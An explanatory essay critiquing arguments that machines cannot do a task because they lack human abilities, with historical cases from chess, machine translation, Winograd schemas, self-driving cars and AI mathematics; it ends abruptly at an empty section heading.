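# Meatbag Chauvinism: Human Cognition as the Standard for What AI Can Do

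## What the objection says

Meatbag chauvinism is a mocking name for the common assumption that a machine can do a task only if it has the mental abilities that humans bring to it. The assumption is usually part of an incapability claim, a statement that machines cannot do some task, now or ever. For example, someone says that software will never write a good novel because it has felt nothing, or that it cannot diagnose an illness because it doesn't know what being ill is like. Either claim may turn out to be true, but each infers what software can do from what it can feel or understand, and people who use the label think that this step mostly goes unexamined.

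The step matters to anyone planning around automation. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know which tasks machines will take over and roughly when, and it may plan for the wrong date if it relies on a claim about what machines can't do that rests on a bad premise. Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and are then trained further to hold conversations, write code and work through problems.

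### An argument with a premise missing

In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Humans do task T by using ability G.
2. The machine lacks G.
3. So the machine cannot do T.

The conclusion does not follow, because line 1 describes only how one kind of creature does T. Something else might be able to do T in another way. The argument also needs the necessity premise, that nothing can do T without G. In logical notation, this is ∀x (x can do T → x has G), where x ranges over people, animals and machines. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

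A pocket calculator shows why the extra line matters. A person who multiplies 4,817 by 362 on paper remembers times tables, keeps the columns straight and understands quantity well enough to notice if the answer is far too small. The calculator reaches 1,743,754 by switching binary digits according to fixed rules, with no grasp of quantity. Lines 1 and 2 are true here and line 3 is false, so the three-line version is invalid.

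The calculator refutes only one necessity premise, that multiplication requires a grasp of quantity. Multiplication is also a favorable case for the argument, because it has exact rules and answers that anyone can check. Someone who doubts that a machine could run a school can fairly reply that running a school is nothing like multiplying, and the argument then has to address what running a school requires.

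Some necessity premises are true by definition. If "grieving" means having a certain feeling, then nothing without feelings grieves, and no experiment will show otherwise. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against building too much into such definitions. They point out that once the definition of an ability includes the physical material that carries it out, logic alone rules out a silicon machine, and evidence about the machine becomes irrelevant. Such a claim can't be refuted, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict whether families will still pay a person to write the eulogy.

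A weaker version of the argument deserves more respect. Humans are the only things anyone has seen do T, they do it with G, and so a machine without G *probably* won't manage it. This version doesn't assume that G is strictly necessary for T, and it does give some reason for doubt. Millière and Rathkopf themselves accept that research on language models has to begin with human abilities, since those are the only undisputed examples of thinking in language. They want researchers to use the human case as a template for the search but leave open what they will find. How much doubt the weaker argument justifies depends on how hard people have looked for other ways of doing T.

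### Same means, same range, same score

People who hold machines to "the human standard" can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the machine has to work by the same *means* as a person. This standard suits claims about what the machine is like inside, such as whether it understands a sentence as a reader does, or whether psychologists could learn about people by studying it. On its own it supports no claim about results, since the calculator fails it completely and still multiplies. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny a machine competence only because it works differently from a human.

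They may mean that the machine has to cover the same *range* of tasks as a person. That is the right standard for claims about generality, such as whether one system could stand in for a whole employee. "Human-level AI" usually refers to this standard too, though authors disagree about which tasks and which humans count, and definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on whether humans set the range at all. A machine fails this standard if it can't do even one of the tasks, so it can keep failing for years while it takes over one task after another.

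Or they may mean that the machine gets the same *score* as people on a particular task. This needs a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same test. The group must be specified because "as good as a human" could mean as good as a medical student or as good as the best specialist in the country. Of the three standards, this is the closest to what a forecaster asks about a single task. Matching a human score shows nothing about how the machine does the task and little about how well it would do others.

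Errors arise when people use evidence about one of these to support a conclusion about another. "It has never been in love, so its love poems will be bad" infers score from means, which works only if writing good love poems requires having been in love. Enthusiasts err in the other direction, by inferring range from score. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how companies and the press go from results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to talk of AI "surpassing humans" or having "PhD-level intelligence". The essay also points out that exams written for people rest on assumptions about them, such as that the candidate has not memorized large parts of the internet. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence that a person could learn to practice law, but weaker evidence that a language model could, because that assumption may not hold for the model.

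### Where the label comes from

In science fiction, "meatbag" is a robot's insult for a human. According to Wiktionary's *meatbag* entry, it began with Bender, the robot in the animated series *Futurama*, and became popular through HK-47, a killer droid in the *Star Wars* universe. Technologists have made similar jokes. Academics in the early days of AI called humans "meat machines", as The Star's *To AI executives, we’re all just ‘meat computers’* (2026) recounts, and Elon Musk has posted that "we are all dumb meat computers compared to digital superintelligence." The phrase "meatbag chauvinism" is informal and polemical, and has no known inventor. It puts the speaker in the place of a robot looking down on a human who believes that only meat can think. However, calling a premise chauvinist does not show that it is false.

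In *The Cosmic Connection*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1973) used "chauvinism" for the assumption that life elsewhere has to resemble life on Earth in some major way. He objected that biologists have only one example to study, because all life on Earth descends from a single origin, so they can't easily tell which of its features are necessary for life and which are accidents. One scientific paper had ruled out life on Mars because the planet's air seemed to contain oxides of nitrogen, which are poisonous. Sagan calculated that the supposed amount was less than the average above Los Angeles. Other people ruled out life on any planet without oxygen, although life on Earth began without it.

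Sagan then turned to carbon chauvinism, the view that living things everywhere consist of carbon compounds, and admitted that he held it himself. His reasons were that carbon is more abundant in the universe than silicon or germanium and, except at very low temperatures, forms a much wider variety of complex compounds. The oxygen premise has the same form as the carbon premise, but Sagan rejected it because the chemistry supported only the carbon premise. He also noted that hardly any laboratory had run experiments at 30 or 40 degrees above absolute zero, so the shortage of known reactions at such temperatures was weak evidence of what could happen there. An incapability claim about AI has the same weakness if nobody has seriously tried to do the task without G.

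Five years after Sagan, the philosopher Ned Block applied the word "chauvinist" to theories of mind in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He called a theory chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them. He was criticizing functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain causal role among a system's inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists had accused physicalism, which identifies pain with a physical state such as a brain state, of chauvinism toward minds without brains. Block replied that functionalism is too liberal. He imagined a body that looks like yours but has little men inside its head, each following one simple rule about which button to press when a certain light comes on. Together they reproduce your behavior and the pattern of inner states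 behind it. Functionalism implies that this system has feelings, which Block found bizarre.

Block also argued against the obvious repair, which is to require that the system match human psychology in the detail that scientists would describe. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and argue in their science journals, then discover that their minds work very differently, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on computation. Denying that they think would be "crude human chauvinism". Block held that being built like us inside is enough for at least the parts of mental life that psychology covers, but that it is not obviously necessary. The claim that it is necessary is the necessity premise again, with thinking in place of task T. Block doubted that any version of functionalism could avoid both faults.

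Block's argument was about which things have minds, whereas meatbag chauvinism is mostly about which things can do a job. Someone can reject the necessity premise for translation, tax returns and surgery and still believe that machines feel nothing. Block's example of the little men also doesn't support inferring a mind from good behavior.

### Anthropocentric bias and its opposite

Scholars mostly avoid the joking term "meatbag chauvinism" and write about anthropocentric bias, which is judging machines by human standards without a reason to think those standards apply. The opposite error is anthropomorphism, crediting machines with human qualities without evidence, as when a user concludes a chatbot is fond of him because it writes warmly in the first person.

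Both terms were at home in research on animals long before language models existed. C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, gave that field a rule against anthropomorphism: never explain what an animal does by a higher mental process if a lower one will account for it. The field had no comparable rule against the opposite mistake. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, argues that researchers treated anthropomorphism as the more basic error and let the other one pass. She also describes a circular habit in the search for what makes humans unique: when a trait turns up in some other species, the search moves on to a new trait. (The AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it, is a close relative.)

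Millière and Rathkopf see a similar imbalance in how researchers test language models. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is able to do under fair conditions. A student who cheats can do well without competence, and a competent student who panics can do badly. When a model does well, researchers readily suspect something like cheating, but when it does badly, they seldom ask whether something like panic was the cause. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers want to calm the hype, which is a decent motive, but think that introducing a second bias is a poor way to correct the first.

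Another mistake is to overrate human ability in the comparison. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for anthropocentrism combined with an inflated picture of human ability. His main case was the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe. Skeptics required an abstract form of this capacity that works across very different situations. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading skeptic, conceded that people do not rely on it for most of their everyday dealings with each other, so the apes were held to a standard that humans meet only some of the time.

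Buckner later brought the charge to AI. Critics of the neural networks of the 2010s complained that these needed millions of training examples where a child needs one. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner answered that the critics had miscounted the child's examples. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides between 6,000 and 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays some of them during sleep. He put the fair total in the tens of thousands. This higher count makes the networks compare better with the child, but only up to a point. By his own figures, the Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million practice games, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. A ratio of more than 2,000 to 1 is hard to explain away, and it looks like a real difference in how the two learned.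 AlphaGo still beat strong players, but how well it plays is a separate question from how it learned.

### The uneven ability profile

In people, one skill is a fair guide to neighboring skills. This doesn't hold for AI, which is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, an unevenness many writers call jaggedness. AI systems now settle research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. Yet the best models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. They get nearly all of these right on a single try, but fail noticeably more often when they have to answer every close variant of the same question correctly.

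AI's weak spots change from one generation of models to the next. The Yale Review reports a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem, about how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, included the detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems. Those models are now old, and their failures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

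A machine that can't add up the kiwis may still be able to check a proof, and one that writes a brilliant proof may still get sums wrong. A sensible employer wouldn't ask a job applicant who failed to add up the kiwis to check a proof, but the same inference is unsafe for a machine. Its failure at one task is evidence about another only if both tasks draw on the same abilities in the machine, and we can't determine that from how abilities go together in people. People also have an uneven profile if a calculator sets the standard. A calculator multiplies better than any of us, but nobody concludes that we are unfit to run a school.

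## Finding the hidden premise in a claim that AI cannot do something

People who make an incapability claim seldom state its necessity premise, so the listener has to work it out. Asking why a machine couldn't do the task usually helps, because the answer tends to include the human ability, G, that the speaker assumes the task requires.

In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT, gave an unusually full list of what a good translator of novels must have: native or near-native command of the target language, good knowledge of the original language, preferably time spent living among its speakers, acquaintance with the author's life and the society in the novel, imagination, and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of an acceptable machine translation of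 real literature, because the job takes cultural and artistic abilities "that cannot be built into a machine."

Each item can be tested by asking whether anyone could tell from the translation that it was missing. Poor command of English shows on the page, so the premise holds for that item, though almost by definition. People pick up idioms and manners by spending time among native speakers, but a translator who had learned them from books could produce the same pages. For imagination, the answer depends on what the word means. If it means finding a phrase that no dictionary offers, a good translation does need it, and a critic can look for such phrases in a machine's output. If it means picturing the scene in one's head, someone still has to show that good phrases can't be produced without it.

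The words "cannot be built into a machine" express a different premise, that machines lack G and always will. Both premises need checking, because the claim can fail if machines do the task without G or if they acquire it.

It also matters whether the claim is about current machines or all possible ones. "No machine can do this yet" describes current machines, and anyone can check it by trying them. "No machine can do this without G" also covers machines that nobody has built, so today's failures are only weak evidence for it. Speakers often switch between the two claims without noticing, and a forecaster who plans for "never" when the evidence supports only "not yet" may be badly surprised.

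### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." They were optimists who had written their own chess program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* entry, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. But they shared many doubters' premise that playing chess very well takes nearly all of human intelligence.

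Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used the same premise in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) to reach a more skeptical conclusion. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could might come along, but it would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He labeled this speculation and added that his opinions might change.

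The necessity premise was about as plainly false for chess as it is for multiplication. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without any general intelligence. Daniel Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017) quotes Kasparov's later description of a machine that evaluated 200 million moves a second and won by "brute number-crunching force." *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, points out that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality."

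Davis was writing between the two matches, after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996 by working out where it was weak. He took that win as a sign that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, since stepping back from the game to study one's opponent is the kind of abstraction that Deep Blue lacked. Deep Blue won in 1997 without this ability, so beating the champion didn't require it. Davis still had a point about adaptability, and players have since found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs too.

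### Playpens and pronouns

Language looked like a better case for the premise. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) described a boy, John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator has to choose if the target language has a separate word for each. Every reader picks the playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

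Bar-Hillel explained that readers know roughly how big these things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, had hoped that a program could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia," an idea he called "utterly chimerical," because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on, without having stored any of this. He allowed that a machine might make such inferences too, but said that nobody had a serious proposal for how.

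The lack of a proposal is a reason to say "not in the foreseeable future," as Bar-Hillel did elsewhere in the same paper, but not to say that no such program is imaginable. His claim did very well as a forecast for the foreseeable future, and translation software still needed human editors for decades. Today's language models, however, interpret the pen as a playpen, and when asked, they also answer that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen.

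These models, then, largely have the ability that Bar-Hillel thought necessary, as he described it. He said that knowledge of relative sizes was not "at the disposal" of the computer, and training on enormous amounts of text has since made it available. So his necessity premise has held up rather well, and his mistake was to dismiss the idea that a machine could have so much knowledge. If what the models have isn't real knowledge, then real knowledge isn't necessary for reading the sentence.

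His full standard was output as good as a qualified translator's, with no editor. Whether machines have met it depends on the text and the pair of languages. Margaret Masterman (1959), who led a Cambridge group working on language and computers, had answered his example by arguing that fully automatic translation was feasible if it only had to be "reasonably idiomatic." People now often want no more than that from a translation app.

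Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, built a test out of similar ambiguities in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, and two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop the test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The program gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and picks between two answers. A crude rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. The designers also ruled out sentences that a program could solve from word associations, such as one about a racecar going "fast."

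Levesque and his colleagues thought that a high score on the test would require common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of things like sizes and motives, and the ability to reason with it. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In 2018, systems built on one of the best language models of the day still did no better on a version of the test than always giving the most common answer. In November 2019, a system scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

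Hofstadter foresaw this in a February 2011 email to Davis, writing that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. His view had changed considerably since 1979, when he expected that only a general intelligence would win at chess.

Kocijan and colleagues concede that they had assumed a necessity premise. People use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the designers had assumed that a computer must do so too. Kocijan and colleagues think the winning systems had learned patterns from very large amounts of text and from practice on similar puzzles, and they saw little evidence that these systems could reason consistently about everyday matters. Current models do this much better, but the earlier ones had already passed the test, so passing did not require common sense in the full form the designers had in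 mind. It may still require a more limited form, since nobody has shown that a program with no everyday knowledge can pass.

### Left turns

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote in 2004 about a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They thought so many factors were involved that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does. Susskind traces this line of thought to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Good drivers can't fully explain how they drive, so, the argument went, no programmer can write down the rules and no computer can follow them.

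Here G belongs to the programmer rather than the machine. The premise is that a machine can do a task only by following rules that someone has first worked out from how people do it. In an earlier paper with David Autor, Levy and Murnane had been careful to say only that nobody could state such rules "at present." But as Susskind notes, most of the economic models that followed treated tasks without such rules as impossible for machines.

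*The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, recounts Google's announcement in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Left turns continued to cause trouble for years. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) relayed complaints from Chandler, Arizona, where vans run by Waymo, Google's sister company, hesitated so long at one unprotected left turn near the company's offices that several neighbors said they hated the vans. Rides without a safety driver were still very rare at the time.

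By September 2026, Waymo was offering driverless rides to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Engineers got this far without discovering the bakery driver's rules, so the premise was false. Early Google cars compared their sensor readings with hand-made maps, and Autor likened them to trains running on invisible tracks. But Waymo's cars have a somewhat easier task than the truck driver. They drive only in areas the company has chosen, and they can get help from remote staff. Hubbard reports that these staff helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides, and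 that by the end of July the company had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Someone who said in 2004 that machines would never handle everything a driver meets without human help could still be right.

### Proofs and persuasion

In research mathematics, the ability people usually have in mind is insight, a grasp of *why* something is true. The physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), where he argued that mathematical understanding can't consist in running an algorithm. His claim is about how understanding works, so he could hold it whatever theorems machines prove. The everyday version is that machines have no insight and so can only rework known results, a prediction that failed in 2026.

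One of the results that refuted it concerned the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such rule sends some line into itself, which lets mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces. The open question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense, sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that one of its Claude models had found. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace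 problem* (2026), three independent proof checkers accepted the proof, and the auditors confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

A few weeks earlier, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Six proof checkers have accepted it, but according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), nobody can explain why it works.

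We can't tell from the invariant subspace proof or the Riemann proof whether the models had insight. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the first, so a person can follow its ideas, but so far nobody has learned from the second why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Until someone can say how to detect insight other than by its results, the premise that mathematics requires it won't help anyone predict which theorems machines will prove.

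People make similar claims about persuasion, which supposedly takes empathy or sincerity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue best, and prepared for an average of eight paid hours. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and the AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

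The researchers had recruited debaters because earlier work found that conversations full of facts and arguments are particularly good at changing people's views on policy. If that is how the AI won, empathy matters less to this task than many people suppose, and quick access to many facts matters more. But the experiment used text conversations, so it doesn't show whether a friend's sincerity would matter more in person.

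### AI-complete tasks

Some researchers believe that certain tasks require every human ability. They call a task AI-complete if it is as hard as building a human-level intelligence. This is the necessity premise with G as large as possible: ∀x (x can do T → x has human-level intelligence). If translation is AI-complete, a pessimist can conclude that good machine translation is a long way off, and an optimist can conclude that whoever achieves it will have solved everything else too.

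The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete," from computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for solving it would solve them all. Computer scientists have proved this for many problems by writing out the conversions. A similar proof that pronoun puzzles are AI-complete would require a method for turning any task a person can do into a pronoun puzzle. People who call a task AI-complete rarely offer such a method. They have usually noticed that the task draws on many kinds of knowledge and concluded that it needs all of intelligence.

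Kocijan and colleagues describe a partial conversion, in which two researchers, Cozman and Munhoz, tried to rewrite brainteasers as pronoun puzzles. In one, Miss Marple hears four girls make statements about a missing jewel, learns that only one of them is telling the truth, works out who has the jewel and smiles "to her." The reader has to solve the mystery to know who "her" is. A writer could make a pronoun's meaning depend on the answer to almost any question this way, so solving *every* pronoun puzzle that anyone could devise may be AI-complete, even though scoring 90% on 273 ordinary sentences was not.

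Bar-Hillel's argument also depends on the distinction between every conceivable instance of a task and the instances that come up in practice. He admitted that a scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen, but argued that a translation service would need a human editor as long as such sentences sometimes turned up. He also warned that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%. So when someone calls a task AI-complete, it helps to ask which instances they mean, since employers mostly pay for the ones that come up in practice.

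### How much the record proves

A claim that no machine will ever do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so cases like these don't show that people who say "never" are always wrong. Suppose that people have made 100 such claims and that machines have since done 30 of the tasks. Every settled claim has turned out false, even if the other 70 are all true. People also tend to remember the doubters who were spectacularly wrong, because they make better stories than those who were quietly right.

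Claims with a date are fairer evidence because they can prove right or wrong, and the doubters have often been right about them. David Levy, an international master at chess, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won the bet, and that in 1984 a panel of experts still couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Simon's ten-year forecast missed by thirty years. Bar-Hillel advised the field to build tools for human translators instead of waiting for full automation, which was good advice for the rest of the century. More recently, enthusiasts predicted too early that AI would replace radiologists.

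Announcements of success can be wrong too. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them, nearly half, turned out to be in earlier papers. Counting all 32 as new mathematics would have overstated what AI had done.

In the cases above, doubters did better with "not yet" than with "not without G." Machines learned to play chess, drive and solve Winograd schemas without the ability they supposedly needed, at least in the form that people had described. Translation is the exception, because machines seem to have acquired the ability it was said to require. But these are a few famous examples, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

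These cases also give some support to the necessity premise. Engineers built special-purpose systems for chess and driving, but general language models handled the sentence about the pen, the mathematics and the debates. General language models also solved the Winograd schemas, although engineers had given them extra training on similar puzzles. Narrower translation programs had failed for decades, and perhaps no narrow program could have succeeded. Hofstadter's guess that the winning program would also be able to talk about poetry was wrong for chess but is true of the models that now translate. Even so, being general is only part of having a mind like ours, and these models became more general without a body or a childhood. Narrow solutions may also exist that nobody looked very hard for once the general ones worked.

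If special-purpose programs have failed at a task for decades, their slow progress may therefore be a poor basis for forecasts, because general systems may solve the task quickly, along with many others, once they are good enough. Accuracy on the Winograd schemas rose from chance to 90% in about two years.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox" because the field's successes get absorbed into other areas, leaving its researchers with the problems they haven't solved. The book in which Hofstadter made his guess about chess also includes Tesler's theorem, the saying that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet.

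Hofstadter's own later remarks on chess look like an example. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He adds that its play reveals nothing about how people play. In 1979 he had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent, and when it wasn't, he decided that winning shows less than he had thought. That seems reasonable, because if a machine without general intelligence can win at chess, then winning doesn't require general intelligence. Kocijan and colleagues learned something about pronouns in the same way, and said in print what they had got wrong.

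Redefinition becomes evasion when someone changes the task to keep the old conclusion. A chess fan might have said in 1990 that no machine would beat Kasparov because machines have no intuition, and then said after 1997 that Deep Blue hadn't really played chess but had only calculated. He is right in one sense of "play", since Deep Blue didn't enjoy the game or hope to win it. But his claim was about who would win, and it was false. He should admit that before making a separate claim about what playing is.

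It helps to check when a critic objected to a test. Hofstadter objected to the Winograd challenge eight years before a program scored 90% on it, so he wasn't changing the standard after a machine had met it. The researcher Charles Ortiz was among those who suggested in 2013 that programs should also have to explain their answers. A critic who calls a test too easy only after a machine passes it deserves more suspicion, though he may still be right. One can also ask whether most people would pass the new test he proposes.

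The best sign that someone has learned from a failed premise is that they are less sure of the next one. Suppose a critic says that chess needs a mind like ours. After Deep Blue wins, he says the same of translation, and once machines can translate, he says it of novels, equally sure each time. He may have learned what chess and translation require, but he hasn't noticed that the same kind of argument has already failed twice.

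## Whether a machine must work the way a human does

Deep Blue won at chess, and a program scored 90% on the Winograd schemas, without the abilities people had thought necessary. A skeptic can accept both results and still distrust the machines, expecting anything so unlike a person to fail eventually where a person wouldn't. Whether that expectation is justified depends on how well we can predict a machine's future results from the way it works.

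### Thinking, swimming and flying

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the best-known version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would immediately give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is "very different from what a man does." Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can still be built to play the game well.

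On this account, passing the test is some evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may still think in its own way. People who treat a chatbot's odd manner as proof that it can't think are using the test in a way that Turing didn't defend. One of his sample exchanges also suggests a drawback of imitating people. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player pauses for about 30 seconds before giving an answer that is 100 too low. Turing didn't say whether the mistake was deliberate. Such mistakes would help a machine pass for a person but make it less useful for work like accounting.

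In his 1984 talk *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim." English speakers say that fish swim and submarines don't, but this has no bearing on how deep a submarine can go. The comparison rebuts a bad argument against machines, but it isn't an argument in their favor. People now quote the line in defense of AI, although Dijkstra was not an enthusiast. In the same talk he attacked the "fundamental dogma" that machines can do whatever we can, only better and more cheaply.

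Airplanes are a better comparison, because we know how engineers came to build them. For centuries inventors tried to make artificial birds, as Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford recount in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). Some attached beaks to their machines, and a 1911 textbook on airplane design still included flapping wings. Hayes and Ford, both AI researchers, think this made sense at first, because nobody knew what kept a bird in the air and copying everything was a way to find out which parts mattered. But progress sped up once builders stopped imitating birds and pursued separate goals, such as lift and control of pitch and yaw, which the Wright brothers achieved one at a time. Engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers, and people could recognize it in a gull's wing only after that.

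An airplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a tree branch or scoop a fish from the ocean. Airlines don't need planes that can do either. Success in flight was also easy to see, because a machine either left the ground or didn't, but it's much harder to tell whether a school principal has shown good judgment. When people can't measure a result, they often look at the method instead, which is reasonable for a person but can be misleading for a machine.

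Critics of AI at the time complained that its programs were "brittle," meaning they worked only in the domain their designers intended. Hayes and Ford replied that nobody would criticize most machines for this, and they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" that would mow the lawn and prepare the taxes. Their reply is fair as long as the work stays inside the domain and the owner can tell where the domain ends.

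### Toasters and chocolate rabbits

Many machines that have replaced human thought don't do anything like thinking. Katja Grace (2020) gives several examples in *Automated intelligence is not AI*. Someone toasting bread near a fire has to watch it, judge how brown it is and adjust, while a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a fixed time. People clean an oven by identifying different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven does it by getting very hot. Carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but anyone who can pour melted chocolate can make one with a mold. A person pouring orange juice has to recognize the glass and judge where it is, while a dispenser has a button that the glass can press only when it is under the tap.

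A chocolate carver's customers can now get rabbits from a mold without paying for his knowledge of rabbits. The mold's designer still had to know what a rabbit looks like, but that thinking was done once, at the factory. The toaster, similarly, has made judgment unnecessary rather than automated it. Neither point helps a carver who is wondering whether to train an apprentice.

The first of Grace's two explanations is about prices. Someone could make toast without any judgment by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that came out well. People watched the bread instead because they had plenty of intelligence and little bread. When engineers later automated such tasks, they replaced human thought with whatever was cheap at the time, such as metal.

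Her other explanation is that human intelligence is flexible enough to be useful for almost everything, so people apply it to a new problem before anyone has a tool for it. If the problem keeps coming up, it becomes worth building a tool that does only that job and frees people to think about something else.

Both explanations fit tasks that repeat. A toaster works well because slices of bread are much alike, and the juice dispenser works because the glass can stand in only a few places. To mold a chocolate portrait of a customer's dog, someone must first make a mold of that dog. In open-ended work, such as running a school or arguing a lawsuit, the next case may differ from the last in ways nobody planned for, so a fixed tool can take over only some of the work.

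However, work can look more open-ended than it is. A person cleaning an oven deals with many kinds of dirt, but enough heat removes them all, so the variety came from the human method rather than the goal. A good eulogy, by contrast, has to differ from family to family because the dead were different people. A forecaster who sees human experts handle many different cases should therefore ask whether the result has to vary too.

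Grace limited her point about prices to the time before computers can act much like brains. Language models have since made a kind of flexible intelligence cheap, so a business can now automate tasks that come up too rarely to justify a special tool. The models can also make special tools. A clerk with 10,000 invoices to sort can have a model read every one, or have it write a short program that sorts them all by fixed rules. The second method uses flexible intelligence to design the tool, much as the maker of the rabbit mold did, and the finished program needs no intelligence to run.

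### Mechanistic chauvinism

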